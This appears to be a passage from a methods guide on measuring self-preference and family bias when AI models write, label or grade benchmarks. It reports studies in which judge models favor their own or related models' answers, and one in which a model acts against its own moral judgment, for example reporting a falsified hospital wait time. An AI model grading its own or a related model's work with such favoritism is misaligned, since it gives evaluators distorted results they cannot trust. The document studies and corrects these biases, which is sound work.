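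Judges also differ in strictness, which causes the same problem. Ansari and colleagues had their judges both rank answers and score them from 0 to 5. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other judges did but scored them 0.75 points lower, so the scores alone would suggest a bias against itself. Terra probably gives most answers low scores and its own answers somewhat less low ones.

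In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to people in crisis, three judges scored 25 models. Llama 4 Maverick seemed to favor its own family, but its own-family score was 0.009 lower than expected once its general leniency was removed. The paper also compared the own-family results with the other cells in the table. The largest own-family excess was 0.012, while one unrelated pairing departed from expectation by 0.058, so the paper concluded that there was no material self-preference. Comparing own-family cells with the others is useful for any crossed table, since some cells will stand out by chance.

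### What a crossed table of four model families found

*Who Judges Matters* applied this method to judges from four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. The judges compared pairs of answers to 194 general chat prompts. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own answers, so the study measured family advantage and not self-preference.

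An answer got 1 point if the judge chose it in both orders and half a point if the choice changed with the order. The two answers in each pair share one point, so all judges give out the same total and none can be more lenient than another. A column comparison is therefore enough, and it equals the double-centered interaction multiplied by 4/3, the factor for four families. Agreement with labels has no fixed total, so a benchmark of verdict labels still needs the adjustment for labelers.

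| Family | Average points from its own family's judge | Average points from the other judges | Row difference | Column difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

The differences along the rows mostly reflect how good each family's answers were, and their correlation with the families' estimated ability was 0.95. They make Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look neutral. The differences down the columns had a correlation of −0.24 with ability, and Qwen and Yi had the same advantage. The column differences ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and averaged 6.7 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4).

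A family's judge might also be better than the others at seeing what is good about that family's answers. To check, the researchers asked people to compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Two annotators agreed on 266 pairs, of which the researchers could analyze 248. Without the human verdicts, the regression coefficient for sharing a family was 0.370, meaning that sharing a family multiplied the odds in an answer's favor by about 1.45. If the judges had simply been rewarding better answers, including the human verdicts should have lowered the coefficient, but it was 0.382.

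This is good evidence against quality as the main explanation, but the human check was noisy. The two annotators had a kappa of 0.482, and when they agreed with each other, the judges matched their verdict on 57.1% of those pairs. Always giving the most common verdict would have matched 42.1%.

Predictability explained more of the result. Earlier studies had also found that judges prefer predictable text. The judges assigned about twice the probability per token (a word or word fragment) to text from their own family. Adding this probability to the regression cut the family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. The researchers don't claim that predictability caused 61% of the advantage, because text can be both more predictable and better. They also measured predictability on only the first 400 characters of each answer.

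The size of the advantage depended on the setup. Removing Qwen as a judge lowered the average from 6.7 to 3.7 points, and across 72 versions of the analysis the advantage ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. It varied partly because the judges changed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. Gemma did so in 78.8%. Each change counts as a tie, which hides any family preference in that pair. When the researchers kept only the stable choices, the average advantage rose to 21.1 points, but they don't treat this as a corrected estimate because far more of those choices came from Qwen than from Gemma.

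### Using people or other models as a reference

A crossed table only compares models with one another. Another approach is to measure the quality of each answer from outside and ask whether a judge gives its own answers more than that quality would predict. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, did this with a regression. Leaving out an adjustment for the aspect of quality under evaluation, it is

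judge's score = baseline for that judge + sensitivity × human score + self-bias + family bias

The self-bias term applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and the family term only when another model from its family did. The baseline accounts for how strict or lenient a judge is, and the sensitivity for how strongly its scores respond to quality. Suppose the baseline is 0, the sensitivity is 0.8 and the self-bias is 0.25. If people rate two answers at 0.5, the judge would give an unrelated model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65.

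Spiliopoulou and colleagues used 5,364 answers from nine models, with each answer rated by three people. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, and Llama 3 8B rated its own lower than their quality warranted. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most averages fell between 0.90 and 1.00, but about the same size as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

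The regression depends on people and judges using the same criteria. If a judge rates long answers higher than people do, and also writes long answers, the regression will count the difference as self-bias. Human raters can also disagree with each other. In this study, all three human raters gave the same rating 81% of the time, but most ratings were high, and a measure that corrects for chance agreement averaged only 0.28. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with ratings from one model family as the reference, excluding that family's models from the comparison, and got similar results.

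*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a simpler measure, the DBG score. It is the rate at which a judge prefers its own answers minus the rate at which those answers win under a "gold" judgment. The gold judgment combines the verdicts of three models from outside the comparison: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

One of their comparisons shows why a table needs more than two families. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B each judged Qwen's answers against Llama's. Qwen's answers won 52.3% of the time when Qwen judged and 50.0% when Llama did. Bias in either judge could explain the 2.3-point gap. Qwen's answers won 54.5% of the time under the gold judgment, so by this measure Qwen undervalued its own answers by 2.2 points and Llama undervalued them by 4.5.

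The DBG score's accuracy depends on how accurate its gold judgment is. When people compared 100 pairs of answers for helpfulness, they agreed with the gold judgment on 74. The overall win rates were still similar, at 63% for people and 66% for the gold judgment, because some of the disagreements cancelled out.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* also uses outside models, but to find answers of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equal. They counted how often a judge chose its own answer over an equal one in both orders, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, for example, chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its self-preference was 30.7 percentage points. When people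 sorted answers with close scores into groups of equal quality, they agreed with the automated method on 79.8% of pairs.

A judge that favors its own answers may be responding to something its whole model family shares. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined this in *CSWBench*, using 180 short stories that mix Chinese and English. For each story, they took the judge's score on a 20-point scale and subtracted the average score given by three human raters. They compared these differences, or residuals, across stories from different sources.

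GPT-5.6 Sol's residuals were 0.450 points higher for its own stories than for stories from other families, and 0.522 points higher for stories by the other GPT models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance, so there was no sign that Sol favored its own stories over those of the other GPT models. Only preventing Sol from grading its own stories would have left the other two models' scores inflated.

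However, Jiang and colleagues had only 15 stories by Sol in this sample, so Sol may still have a moderate extra preference for its own work. The other judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, didn't clearly favor its own stories. On longer stories, the estimates were too imprecise to show whether either judge favored its own.

### Bias or uncertainty?

Some apparent self-preference comes only from uncertainty, because a judge that can't tell which answer is right will sometimes pick its own wrong one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* uses a replacement test to separate this uncertainty from actual self-preference.

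The test uses questions on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer. The remaining self-preference is the probability that the judge still picks its own answer minus the probability that it picks another model's answer that also lost to the reference.

On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 42.7% of the time, a self-preference of 19.3 percentage points. This result comes from only 50 questions. Llama 3.2 3B picked its own wrong answers 18.7% of the time and other models' about 31.3% of the time, so it showed no self-preference.

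Across all 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the original self-preference remained, and half of the experiments no longer had a statistically significant effect. The average reduction was about 99% for mathematics, but smaller on open-ended tasks, at about 79% for following instructions and 68% for truthfulness. The open-ended results are less certain because other models had decided which answers were worse.

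Uncertainty also affects crossed tables of judges. A judge is most likely to be unsure about the questions it got wrong, while an unrelated judge may detect the mistake. The first judge will then support its own wrong answers more than the other judges do, even if it treats every author alike. Double-centering can't remove this effect because it adjusts for a judge's average over the whole benchmark, not for its uncertainty on particular questions. A builder who uses judges should therefore also run the replacement test.

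If a labeler is so uncertain that it is equally likely to call an action right or wrong, its verdict label adds noise to the table but gives no model an advantage.

### When a moral item has no gold answer

A crossed table doesn't require correct answers, so a builder can calculate all its differences and interactions for contested dilemmas. For arithmetic questions, a candidate's average across several labelers roughly reflects how often it is right, but for contested dilemmas it only shows how closely the candidate agrees with what these labelers usually say. A model with unusual but well-reasoned moral views would have a low average. Subtracting the average removes the candidate's general agreement with the labelers, which may have little to do with the quality of its judgment.

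The interaction that remains shows how much more a candidate agrees with its own family than this general agreement would predict, but not whether the extra agreement is a mistake. When A′ sided with A on 130 of the 200 disputed dilemmas, the two models may have shared a bias, or they may have noticed something that B missed. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks for AI agents, had the same problem with its judges. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its relative GPT-5.6 Luna second of nine models, while the other two judges ranked Luna fourth. The researchers couldn't tell whether Sol was recognizing its family or really disagreed with the other judges about quality, so they called Luna's combined ranking the least trustworthy number in their results. A report on a moral benchmark with a large interaction should give the same warning about the affected candidate's score.

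A small interaction doesn't show that the labels are sound. If all three labelers share a leaning, a candidate that shares it too will score higher against all three sets of labels and look stronger in the table.

Human ratings can reveal a shared leaning, but on a contested dilemma they record the views of the particular people who gave them. Suppose 60% of raters would eat the disappointing dinner and 40% would tell their friend the truth. The regression in *Play Favorites* would then measure how far a judge departs from these raters in favor of its own family. Some of that departure could come from a moral view that the family shares and the raters reject, just as a taste for long answers could look like self-bias. The residuals in *CSWBench* would have the same limitation. A builder can still use both methods, but should say who the raters were and keep the 60–40 split instead of recording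 the majority's choice as correct.

Gold judgments from other models add less, because on a contested dilemma the three models behind a DBG score are just three more labelers. The score becomes a column comparison against their combined verdict. For the same reason, calling two moral answers equal in quality would mean only that two outside judges liked them equally.

The replacement test needs a known bad answer, which a contested dilemma doesn't have. In a related test, a builder could take a relative of the judge and an unrelated model that chose the same action, and have the judge grade both explanations. Several unrelated judges would also grade them, to allow for real differences between the explanations. If the judge gave its relative a higher grade than the other judges did, the verdict couldn't be the reason. This test would detect a preference for the family's writing or reasoning,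 but not an advantage that comes from reaching the same verdicts.

One crossed study used a task without right answers. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, and repeat this 30 times. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made each one. Because every model chose from the same prewritten sentences, writing style couldn't affect the ratings.

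Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but most of the other judges also rated its selections highly. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and the average rating of each model's selections, Chae and colleagues found a self-preference of 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. In a second analysis, which kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them, the overall effect was not significant.

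Although the judges showed no overall favoritism when they rated the selections, the models' selections differed in recognizable ways. A simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance, and each model's selections resembled one another more than chance would predict. If one model's selections had been the answer key, that model would probably have had an advantage in matching them. A benchmark that scores candidates by whether they match a labeler's verdicts can therefore have a large own-label advantage even if the labeler would show no bias as a judge.

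## Choosing which model to swap, and what each swap shows

A builder with one finished answer key can look for an advantage by changing one model and scoring the candidates again. This tests some explanations for a high score without requiring a full crossed table. The labeler is the obvious model to change, but there are other options.

| What the builder changes | What stays the same | What the change can reveal |
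|---|---|---|
| Labeler, to a model from another developer | Scenarios, candidates' answers | Own-label or family advantage, mixed with how easy each labeler is to match |
| Labeler, from the candidate itself to a sibling | Scenarios, answers, model family | How much of the advantage is specific to one model |
| Labeler, to a model whose family has no candidate | Scenarios, answers | Scores free of family advantage |
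| Scenario writer | Labeler, candidates | Effects of subject matter and style |
| Wording, through another model's paraphrase | Plot, options, labeler, candidates | Effects of style alone |
| Author name shown to a judge | The text it grades | Effects of believed authorship |
| Labeler, to people | Scenarios, answers | Leanings that the model labelers share |

### Counting the disputed items first

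Labels from a second model are cheap, and a builder can compare the two keys before scoring any candidates. Since a candidate's score can change only on items where the labelers disagree, the share of disputed items, d, limits the shift:

shift = share of items matching only A − share matching only B ≤ d

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares two such keys in a study of whether models act on their own moral judgment. One key came from the design of the scenarios, in which one option follows a moral norm and another breaks it. For the other key, a model that hadn't written the scenario picked the option it considered right. The keys disagreed on 26 of 288 scenarios, or 9%, so replacing one with the other could move a candidate's score by at most nine points. In 23 of the 26, the model preferred a neutral option, such as asking for more time. If a benchmark accepted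 neutral options as correct, at most three items would remain in dispute, and no candidate's score could move by much more than one point.

The bound gives the largest possible shift, but the number of items determines how precisely a builder can measure the actual one. Suppose a benchmark has 500 items and the labelers disagree on 9%, or 45. A candidate that matches A on 35 of these and B on 10 scores 25/500, or 5 points, higher on A's key. Each item adds 1 to the difference, subtracts 1 or leaves it unchanged, so the standard error is

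√((d − shift²) / number of items) = √((0.09 − 0.05²) / 500) = 0.0132

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 2.6 points, so the true shift probably lies between 2.4 and 7.6 points. A two-point shift would be too small to distinguish from zero. The builder would need about 1,760 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift that small at the same rate of disagreement. These figures assume two options per item. With more options, a candidate may match neither labeler on some disputed items, which makes both the possible shift and the margin smaller.

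Some of the disagreement may arise because a labeler can give the same item different labels on different runs. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges grade 500 comparisons three times each. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same verdict all three times on every comparison, while GPT-6 Luna did so on only 81%. A builder should therefore run the original labeler a second time and count how many labels change. If swapping in a different model changes hardly any more labels than the rerun does, the swap mostly adds noise.

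### Another developer's labeler

In the crossed table of labelers A, B and C, candidate A′ scores 0.90 on A's labels and 0.84 on B's. A builder who only swaps A for B can't tell whether favoritism caused the six-point drop, because B's labels could be harder to match or, if A and B are judges, B could be stricter.

Adding a candidate from B's family and one from neither family helps to separate these explanations:

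- change for A′ = difference between the labelers − A's family advantage
- change for B′ = difference between the labelers + B's family advantage
- change for C′ = difference between the labelers

When B replaces A, B′ rises from 0.82 to 0.86 and C′ falls from 0.74 to 0.73. Subtracting the change for C′ leaves −0.05 for A′ and +0.05 for B′. If B were only harder to match, all three candidates would have fallen by about the same amount. Favoritism in both families would give the adjusted changes for A′ and B′ opposite signs, as they have here. Double-centering makes the same kind of adjustment across a whole table.

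The subtraction makes the estimate somewhat less precise. In the 500-item example, if the related and unrelated candidates answer differently on half of the disputed items, the margin of error on the difference between their shifts is about 3.7 points, compared with 2.6 for one candidate's shift.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, ran a two-way swap on labels that resemble value tags. Their toolkit measures traits such as politeness by having a model read two answers and pick the one that shows more of the trait. They used it to compare four Claude, three GPT and three Gemini models with GPT-4o on 500 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash had originally labeled all the models, including the Gemini ones, so they relabeled all 4,971 comparisons with Claude Haiku 4.5.

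Each trait's score, from −1 to 1, was a version of Cohen's kappa multiplied by the share of comparisons in which the trait applied. The GPT models served as the baseline because they belonged to neither labeler's family. When the labeler changed from Gemini to Claude, the Gemini models' scores fell by an average of 0.025 relative to the GPT models' scores, and the Claude models' scores rose by an average of 0.016. Favoritism would shift the scores in these directions, though both averages are small.

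The averages are small because much larger changes on individual traits mostly cancel out. Ignoring direction, the typical change on a single trait was 0.111 for Gemini models and 0.073 for Claude models. On politeness, Gemini models fell by 0.10 and Claude models rose by 0.18, as predicted. The largest change was on giving conclusions without full reasoning, but it doesn't fit the prediction, because Gemini models fell by 0.54 and Claude models also fell, by 0.19. Part of the reason is that the baseline, GPT-5.1-Chat, scored 0.05 with the Gemini labeler and 0.58 with the Claude labeler.

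Of 40 traits, only politeness and a friendly tone moved by at least 0.05 in the predicted direction for both families. The use of personal pronouns moved by at least that much in the opposite direction for both. This is weak evidence of general favoritism, and Findeis and colleagues treat self-preference as only a possible cause. The two labelers may understand a trait differently, in a way that happens to match one family's style. A higher score also isn't always flattering, since the traits include being more offensive. A builder testing value tags should check each tag separately for opposite signs, because an average over "care", "loyalty" and "honesty" could hide large shifts in all of them.

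On moral verdicts, a labeler that calls more actions wrong is harder for lenient candidates to match and easier for strict ones. If C′ is much more lenient than A′, the change in its score is a poor estimate of how A′'s score would have changed without favoritism. The best baseline is an unrelated candidate that calls actions wrong about as often as the related one does.

Han and Kim tested how far agreement between two developers' models can be trusted, using 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. For 23 pairs of models, the voters clearly favored one model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22 of these pairs, but both got the same pair wrong, so comparing their verdicts would not have exposed the error.

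GPT-6 Luna, which ran with reasoning turned off, clearly favored one model in only 14 of the 23 pairs and agreed with the human voters on seven of those. Keeping only the conclusions that Luna shared with Haiku left eight, seven of which matched the votes. This removed six of Luna's seven mistakes but left 15 pairs without a conclusion. Without the human votes, a builder couldn't tell whether the second judge was confirming a good judge's conclusions or removing a bad judge's mistakes.

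### A sibling of the labeler

If a candidate labels its own test, the builder can replace it as labeler with another model from the same family. Once the builder adjusts for how easy each labeler is to match, the candidate's score should fall by the difference between the own-label advantage and the family advantage. A small drop means that most of any advantage comes from sharing a family with the labeler.

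Ansari and colleagues collected medical rankings from eight judges, two from each of four model families. Judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did, and each family's two judges placed the family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than the six judges from other families did. The researchers caution that the family figure can't separate self-preference from family preference, because half of it comes from judges ranking their own answers.

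Combining the two averages gives a rough estimate, however. Let s be how much higher a model ranks its own answer than unrelated judges do, and f how much higher its sibling ranks that answer. Since one of the seven other judges is the sibling,

s − f/7 = 1.22

(s + f)/2 = 1.27

Solving these gives s ≈ 1.39 and f ≈ 1.16. The sibling's boost was therefore about five-sixths as large as the model's own.

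That is an average, and models in the same family can differ a great deal. Han and Kim measured how much more each judge favored a developer's models than the voters did, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Claude Opus 5.5 favored Anthropic's models by 0.173 more than other developers' models, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 0.129. Claude Haiku 4.5 was biased against them by 0.136. None of these judges had written the answers, so the figures reflect family advantage. Haiku is both smaller and older than the other two, so the study can't separate the effects of size and age.

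Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the Claude labeler in Feedback Forensics. Picking out traits differs from choosing the better answer, but another Claude model might have produced a larger change there. Finding no advantage with one model doesn't show that the rest of its family is neutral.

### A labeler whose family has no candidate

A labeler from outside every candidate's family can't give any of them a family advantage. When such a labeler, N, replaces A, each unrelated candidate's change reflects only the difference between the labelers. The builder can estimate A's family advantage by averaging these changes and subtracting the average from the change for A′, the candidate from A's family. This baseline includes more candidates than one from a swap between A and B, which must exclude B′ because B′ has its own family advantage.

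Finding such a labeler requires checking every model in the setup, including those that receive no score. Findeis and colleagues couldn't use a GPT model as a neutral labeler because they compared every candidate with GPT-4o, so any favoritism toward GPT-4o would have affected all the results. Ansari and colleagues took similar care in their simulated consultations, where a Mistral model played the patient and no Mistral model was a candidate or a judge.

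Even a labeler from outside the candidates' model families may favor some candidates. In Han and Kim's study, GPT-6 Luna scored Anthropic's models 0.245 higher than the voters did, but scored models from its own developer, OpenAI, 0.074 lower. A candidate may also have been trained on the labeler's outputs without the builder knowing, and Li and colleagues found that judges can favor such models. Two outside labelers from different developers are therefore safer than one. If a candidate's score differs sharply between them, the candidate resembles one of the labelers in a way that developer names don't explain.

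### The scenario writer

Changing the scenario writer while keeping the same labeler produces new scenarios, so the candidates have to answer again. One way to do this is to have two models each write half of the benchmark under identical instructions, then compare the results for the two halves.

Reblitz-Richardson used this design, with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 as the writers. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes. The hospital gets a bonus if the average is below 30, and her job depends on that money. She can enter the true figure, enter 29 or ask for an extension. The tested model gets the scenario in two separate prompts. One casts the model as Dana and asks it to act, and the other asks which option Dana should choose.

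The study measures how often a model breaks a norm after judging a different option right. Each model is scored against its own judgment, so no labeler determines its score. The labels serve as an outside check on the scenarios. GPT and Claude labeled only each other's scenarios, and the software blocked any model from labeling scenarios written by a model from the same developer. This check caught three GPT-written scenarios in which the design had the right and wrong options reversed.

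The main results came from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Among scenarios where its answers showed some pull toward the wrong action, it acted against its own judgment in 15% of those Claude wrote and 23% of those GPT wrote, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The gap was much wider when scenarios set loyalty to one's own group against fair treatment, with a rate of 0% for the 11 Claude-written scenarios and 38% for the 13 GPT-written ones.

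Much of this gap came from the way the study counted. OLMo-3 acted in each scenario 32 times, and a scenario counted only if most of those runs broke the norm, so 15 violations counted for nothing and 17 counted in full. A second measure had no such cutoff. It took the probability of the violating option when the model acted and subtracted the probability of that option when the model judged. By that measure the two groups scored 0.13 and 0.22, with overlapping ranges. The writers' scenarios may still differ somewhat, but it would be wrong to conclude that OLMo-3 never contradicts itself on Claude's scenarios.

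Any benchmark that records only a labeler's most common answer has the same cutoff. If a new scenario writer or labeler seems to have a dramatic effect on a few dozen items, the builder should check how many of those items were close to evenly split.

This design would need two changes for a benchmark that uses labels to score candidates. First, cross-labeling changes the writer and labeler together, so a third model should label both halves. Second, an effect on an unrelated model such as OLMo-3 doesn't show that a writer gives an advantage to models from its own family. To test that, the builder should run candidates from both writers' families on both halves and check whether the effects have opposite signs, as with a labeler swap.

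### A paraphrase by another model

Scenarios written by different models differ in both plot and phrasing, and a paraphrase changes only the phrasing. Reblitz-Richardson had GPT rewrite 20 of Claude's loyalty scenarios and Claude rewrite 20 of GPT's, leaving the answer options unchanged. If GPT's phrasing had caused the higher violation rate on its scenarios, Claude's scenarios should have drawn more violations after GPT rewrote them, and GPT's should have drawn fewer after Claude rewrote them.

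The rewriting changed OLMo-3's average probability of violating the norm by 0.03 for Claude's scenarios and 0.07 for GPT's, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. On the majority measure, the rate for GPT's scenarios fell from 0.33 to 0.11, but those rates come from six and nine scenarios. The test was too small to confirm or rule out phrasing as an explanation.

Reblitz-Richardson then read the 24 scenarios behind the original gap, with the labels and the writers' names hidden. His choices matched the intended answer on 10 of Claude's 11 scenarios and 11 of GPT's 13, so mislabeled scenarios in one half don't seem to explain the gap. He was the only reader, though, and he knew the hypothesis. He suspects that GPT's style draws OLMo-3 in slightly more, but he didn't vary style directly.

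A paraphrase test also needs a control, because any rewording can change an answer. OLMo-3 picked a different option 30% of the time when it judged paraphrased versions of the scenarios. A builder should therefore compare another model's paraphrase with one by the original writer. Only the extra answer changes under the other model's paraphrase are evidence that its style matters.

Builders can also paraphrase the candidates' answers before a judge reads them, but the paraphrases may keep traces of the model that wrote the originals. Findeis and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues, who found that models' responses often remained just as identifiable after another model had rephrased them. The choice of paraphraser matters too. Chae and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to put research proposals by ten models into a uniform style, and Claude Opus 4.7 was one of the judges. Haiku rewrote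 every proposal, so its style shouldn't directly favor any one of the ten models, but a paraphraser unrelated to any judge would have been a cleaner choice.

### The author name shown to a judge

A builder can keep an answer the same and change only the name of its supposed author. Any change in the grade must then come from the name. This test applies only to judges, not to labelers that supply verdicts.

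In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 write ten short blog posts each. The models then voted for the best post under each title. The researchers hid the models' names, showed the true ones or swapped them in two ways. Claude voted for its own posts 46.7% of the time with no names, 60% with true names and 18.5% when the posts carried Gemini's name. Gemini's votes for its own posts fell from 45.3% with no names to 11.3% with true ones.

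Gemini's result shows why real names make this test hard to interpret. A name identifies a post as the judge's own, but it also brings in whatever the judge has learned about that model's reputation. The study had only 30 posts, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

In a second experiment with their story-element selections, Chae and colleagues removed the influence of reputation by describing the source only as "your own selection" or "another language model". They paired each judge's selections with selections by others that the judge had rated about equally when no source was given. They then showed every selection under both descriptions, so half of the descriptions were false. Judges rated a selection 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was described as their own than when it was described as another model's. The true source made a difference of only 0.02 points.

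Compared with the earlier ratings, six judges gave higher ratings to selections described as their own and lower ratings to those described as not their own. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease. In ratings of research proposals, the "own" description raised overall scores by about 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

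Ansari and colleagues got a different result when they showed their medical judges every author's true name. Self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. Their judges ranked eight answers side by side, while Chae's rated one selection at a time. Ansari's judges also saw real names, which carry reputations. Either difference might explain the contrast.

Hiding names is still worth doing, because it costs almost nothing. A builder should also remove phrases in which a candidate identifies itself.

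### A human anchor

A human anchor (a subset of items that people labeled) can reveal a leaning that all the models share. For example, all five of Han and Kim's judges scored models from Mistral and Alibaba lower than the voters did.

Swapping the model doesn't show whether the models or the voters are right. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 agreed with the voters less often than the cheaper Haiku and Flash-Lite did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness than casual voters do, though they didn't test this.

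The number of human raters per item also matters. Han and Kim's three low-cost judges all disagreed with the human vote in 15.8% of the comparisons where none of them declared a tie. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. The judges might share a bias, but each comparison had only one voter, so an unusual vote would make all three judges count as wrong. Han and Kim also cite an analysis by the Arena team in which twelve models judged 1,460 comparisons. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Several raters per item would show whether a labeler disagrees with most people or with one person.

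To find out which of two labelers is closer to people, a builder needs human labels only for the items on which the two disagree. In the 500-item example, that is 45 items, so five raters per item would make 225 judgments instead of 2,500. But those 45 items can't reveal a leaning that both labelers share, so the builder should also have people label a random sample of the other 455.

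## How large the advantage is where answers can be checked

Researchers have measured how much a model gains from writing, labeling or grading its own test on mathematics problems and exam questions, which have correct answers, and on translations, which can be assessed by people or automatic measures. They have also partly traced where the gain comes from. The advantage was large in some setups and almost absent in others, and this difference helps predict what will happen on moral items.

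### Seven models that wrote their own tests

For *SILENCER*, Yuan and colleagues had seven models each write multiple-choice tests and record the answers. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from its own model. Every model then took every test, plus two existing benchmarks with human answer keys, MATH for mathematics and MMLU-Pro for language understanding.

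Some tests were harder than others, so the researchers compared relative scores:

relative score = model's accuracy / average accuracy of the reference models on the same test

self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on the human benchmark

Suppose a model scores 66% on its own test and 57% on the human benchmark, and the reference models average 60% on both. Its relative scores are 1.10 and 0.95, so its self-bias is 0.15.

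The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. These are ratios, so converting them to percentage points requires an average accuracy. If the models averaged 70%, a self-bias of 0.103 would put a model's score on its own test about 7.2 points above that average. Since the average includes own-test scores, the gap between a model's own test and the other six would be 8.4 points. For language understanding, that gap would be 4.7 points.

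The human benchmarks were an imperfect reference because some models may have seen their questions in training. A statistical check found signs of this for two of the seven models on MATH and four on MMLU-Pro. Earlier exposure raises a model's score on the human benchmark, which makes its self-bias look too small and the other models' self-bias look too large.

The averages do not have this problem. The seven models were also the reference group, so their relative scores on any test average exactly 1, and the human benchmark cancels out of the average self-bias. An average self-bias of 0.103 means that the models' relative scores on their own tests averaged 1.103. This average is a crossed-table result and is more trustworthy than the figure for any single model.

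The advantage also appeared in later runs that drew reference models from a pool of 16. Average self-bias was 0.121 in mathematics, 0.080 in language understanding and 0.110 in commonsense reasoning. With a simpler method of generating questions, the averages were 0.143, 0.115 and 0.109 respectively.

### Labels contribute more than topics or style

A model that writes its own test might benefit from the labels, topics or phrasing it chooses. To separate these effects, Yuan and colleagues started from the human benchmark and changed one part at a time.

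| What the model supplies | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for human-written questions | 0.0921 | 0.0545 |
| Questions, reworded and labeled by someone else | 0.0247 | 0.0077 |
| Phrasing of human-written questions | 0.0205 | 0.0061 |
| Sum of the three | 0.1373 | 0.0683 |
| Self-bias when the model supplies everything | 0.1032 | 0.0575 |

The researchers attribute 67% of the effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to wrong labels. Those percentages are shares of the sum of three effects, which is larger than the self-bias it is meant to explain, probably because the effects overlap. For example, a model that writes questions on its strongest topics is likely to mislabel fewer of them. It is safer to say that a model's labels alone produce an advantage 89% as large as the full self-bias in mathematics and 95% as large in language understanding.

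"Someone else" in the table was OpenAI's o3-mini, which the researchers used to measure the effect of topics because human annotation would have been impractical at this scale. Two of the seven test writers were also OpenAI models, and any errors they share with o3-mini would distort the figures for those two. The estimate for labels doesn't have this weakness, because it uses questions and answers that people had already written.

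o3-mini also checked the labels on the model-written mathematics tests and judged 87.7% of them correct on average, from 81.9% for Qwen-Plus to 92.7% for QwQ-32B. Correcting the remaining 12% could move a candidate's score by at most about 12 points.

Labelers that disagree on a moral benchmark may each have a defensible answer, so "wrong label" would be a misleading name for this effect there. The same measurement would still work for contested dilemmas, because the average in the table's first row depends only on how much better each model matches its own labels than its peers match them.

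### Translation tests on which every author came first

Grading is another possible source of advantage. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied it with translations into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, languages in which models are relatively weak. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language. All three models translated every text, and the model that wrote it graded the translations from 1 to 6. The researchers converted the grades to ranks, where 1 is best and translations can tie.

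| Author and grader of the test | Rank of Gemini's translations | Rank of GPT's translations | Rank of Claude's translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.222 | 1.525 | 1.564 |
| GPT | 1.509 | 1.222 | 1.782 |
| Claude | 1.457 | 1.506 | 1.123 |

Each model came first on its own test. Gemini ranked 0.26 places higher on its own test than its average on the other two, GPT 0.29 and Claude 0.55. Part of Claude's large figure reflects leniency or ties, because the three translators ranked better on average on its test. Double-centering the table, which removes average differences between tests and between translators, and rescaling by 3/2 gives 0.26 for Gemini, 0.40 for GPT and 0.44 for Claude.

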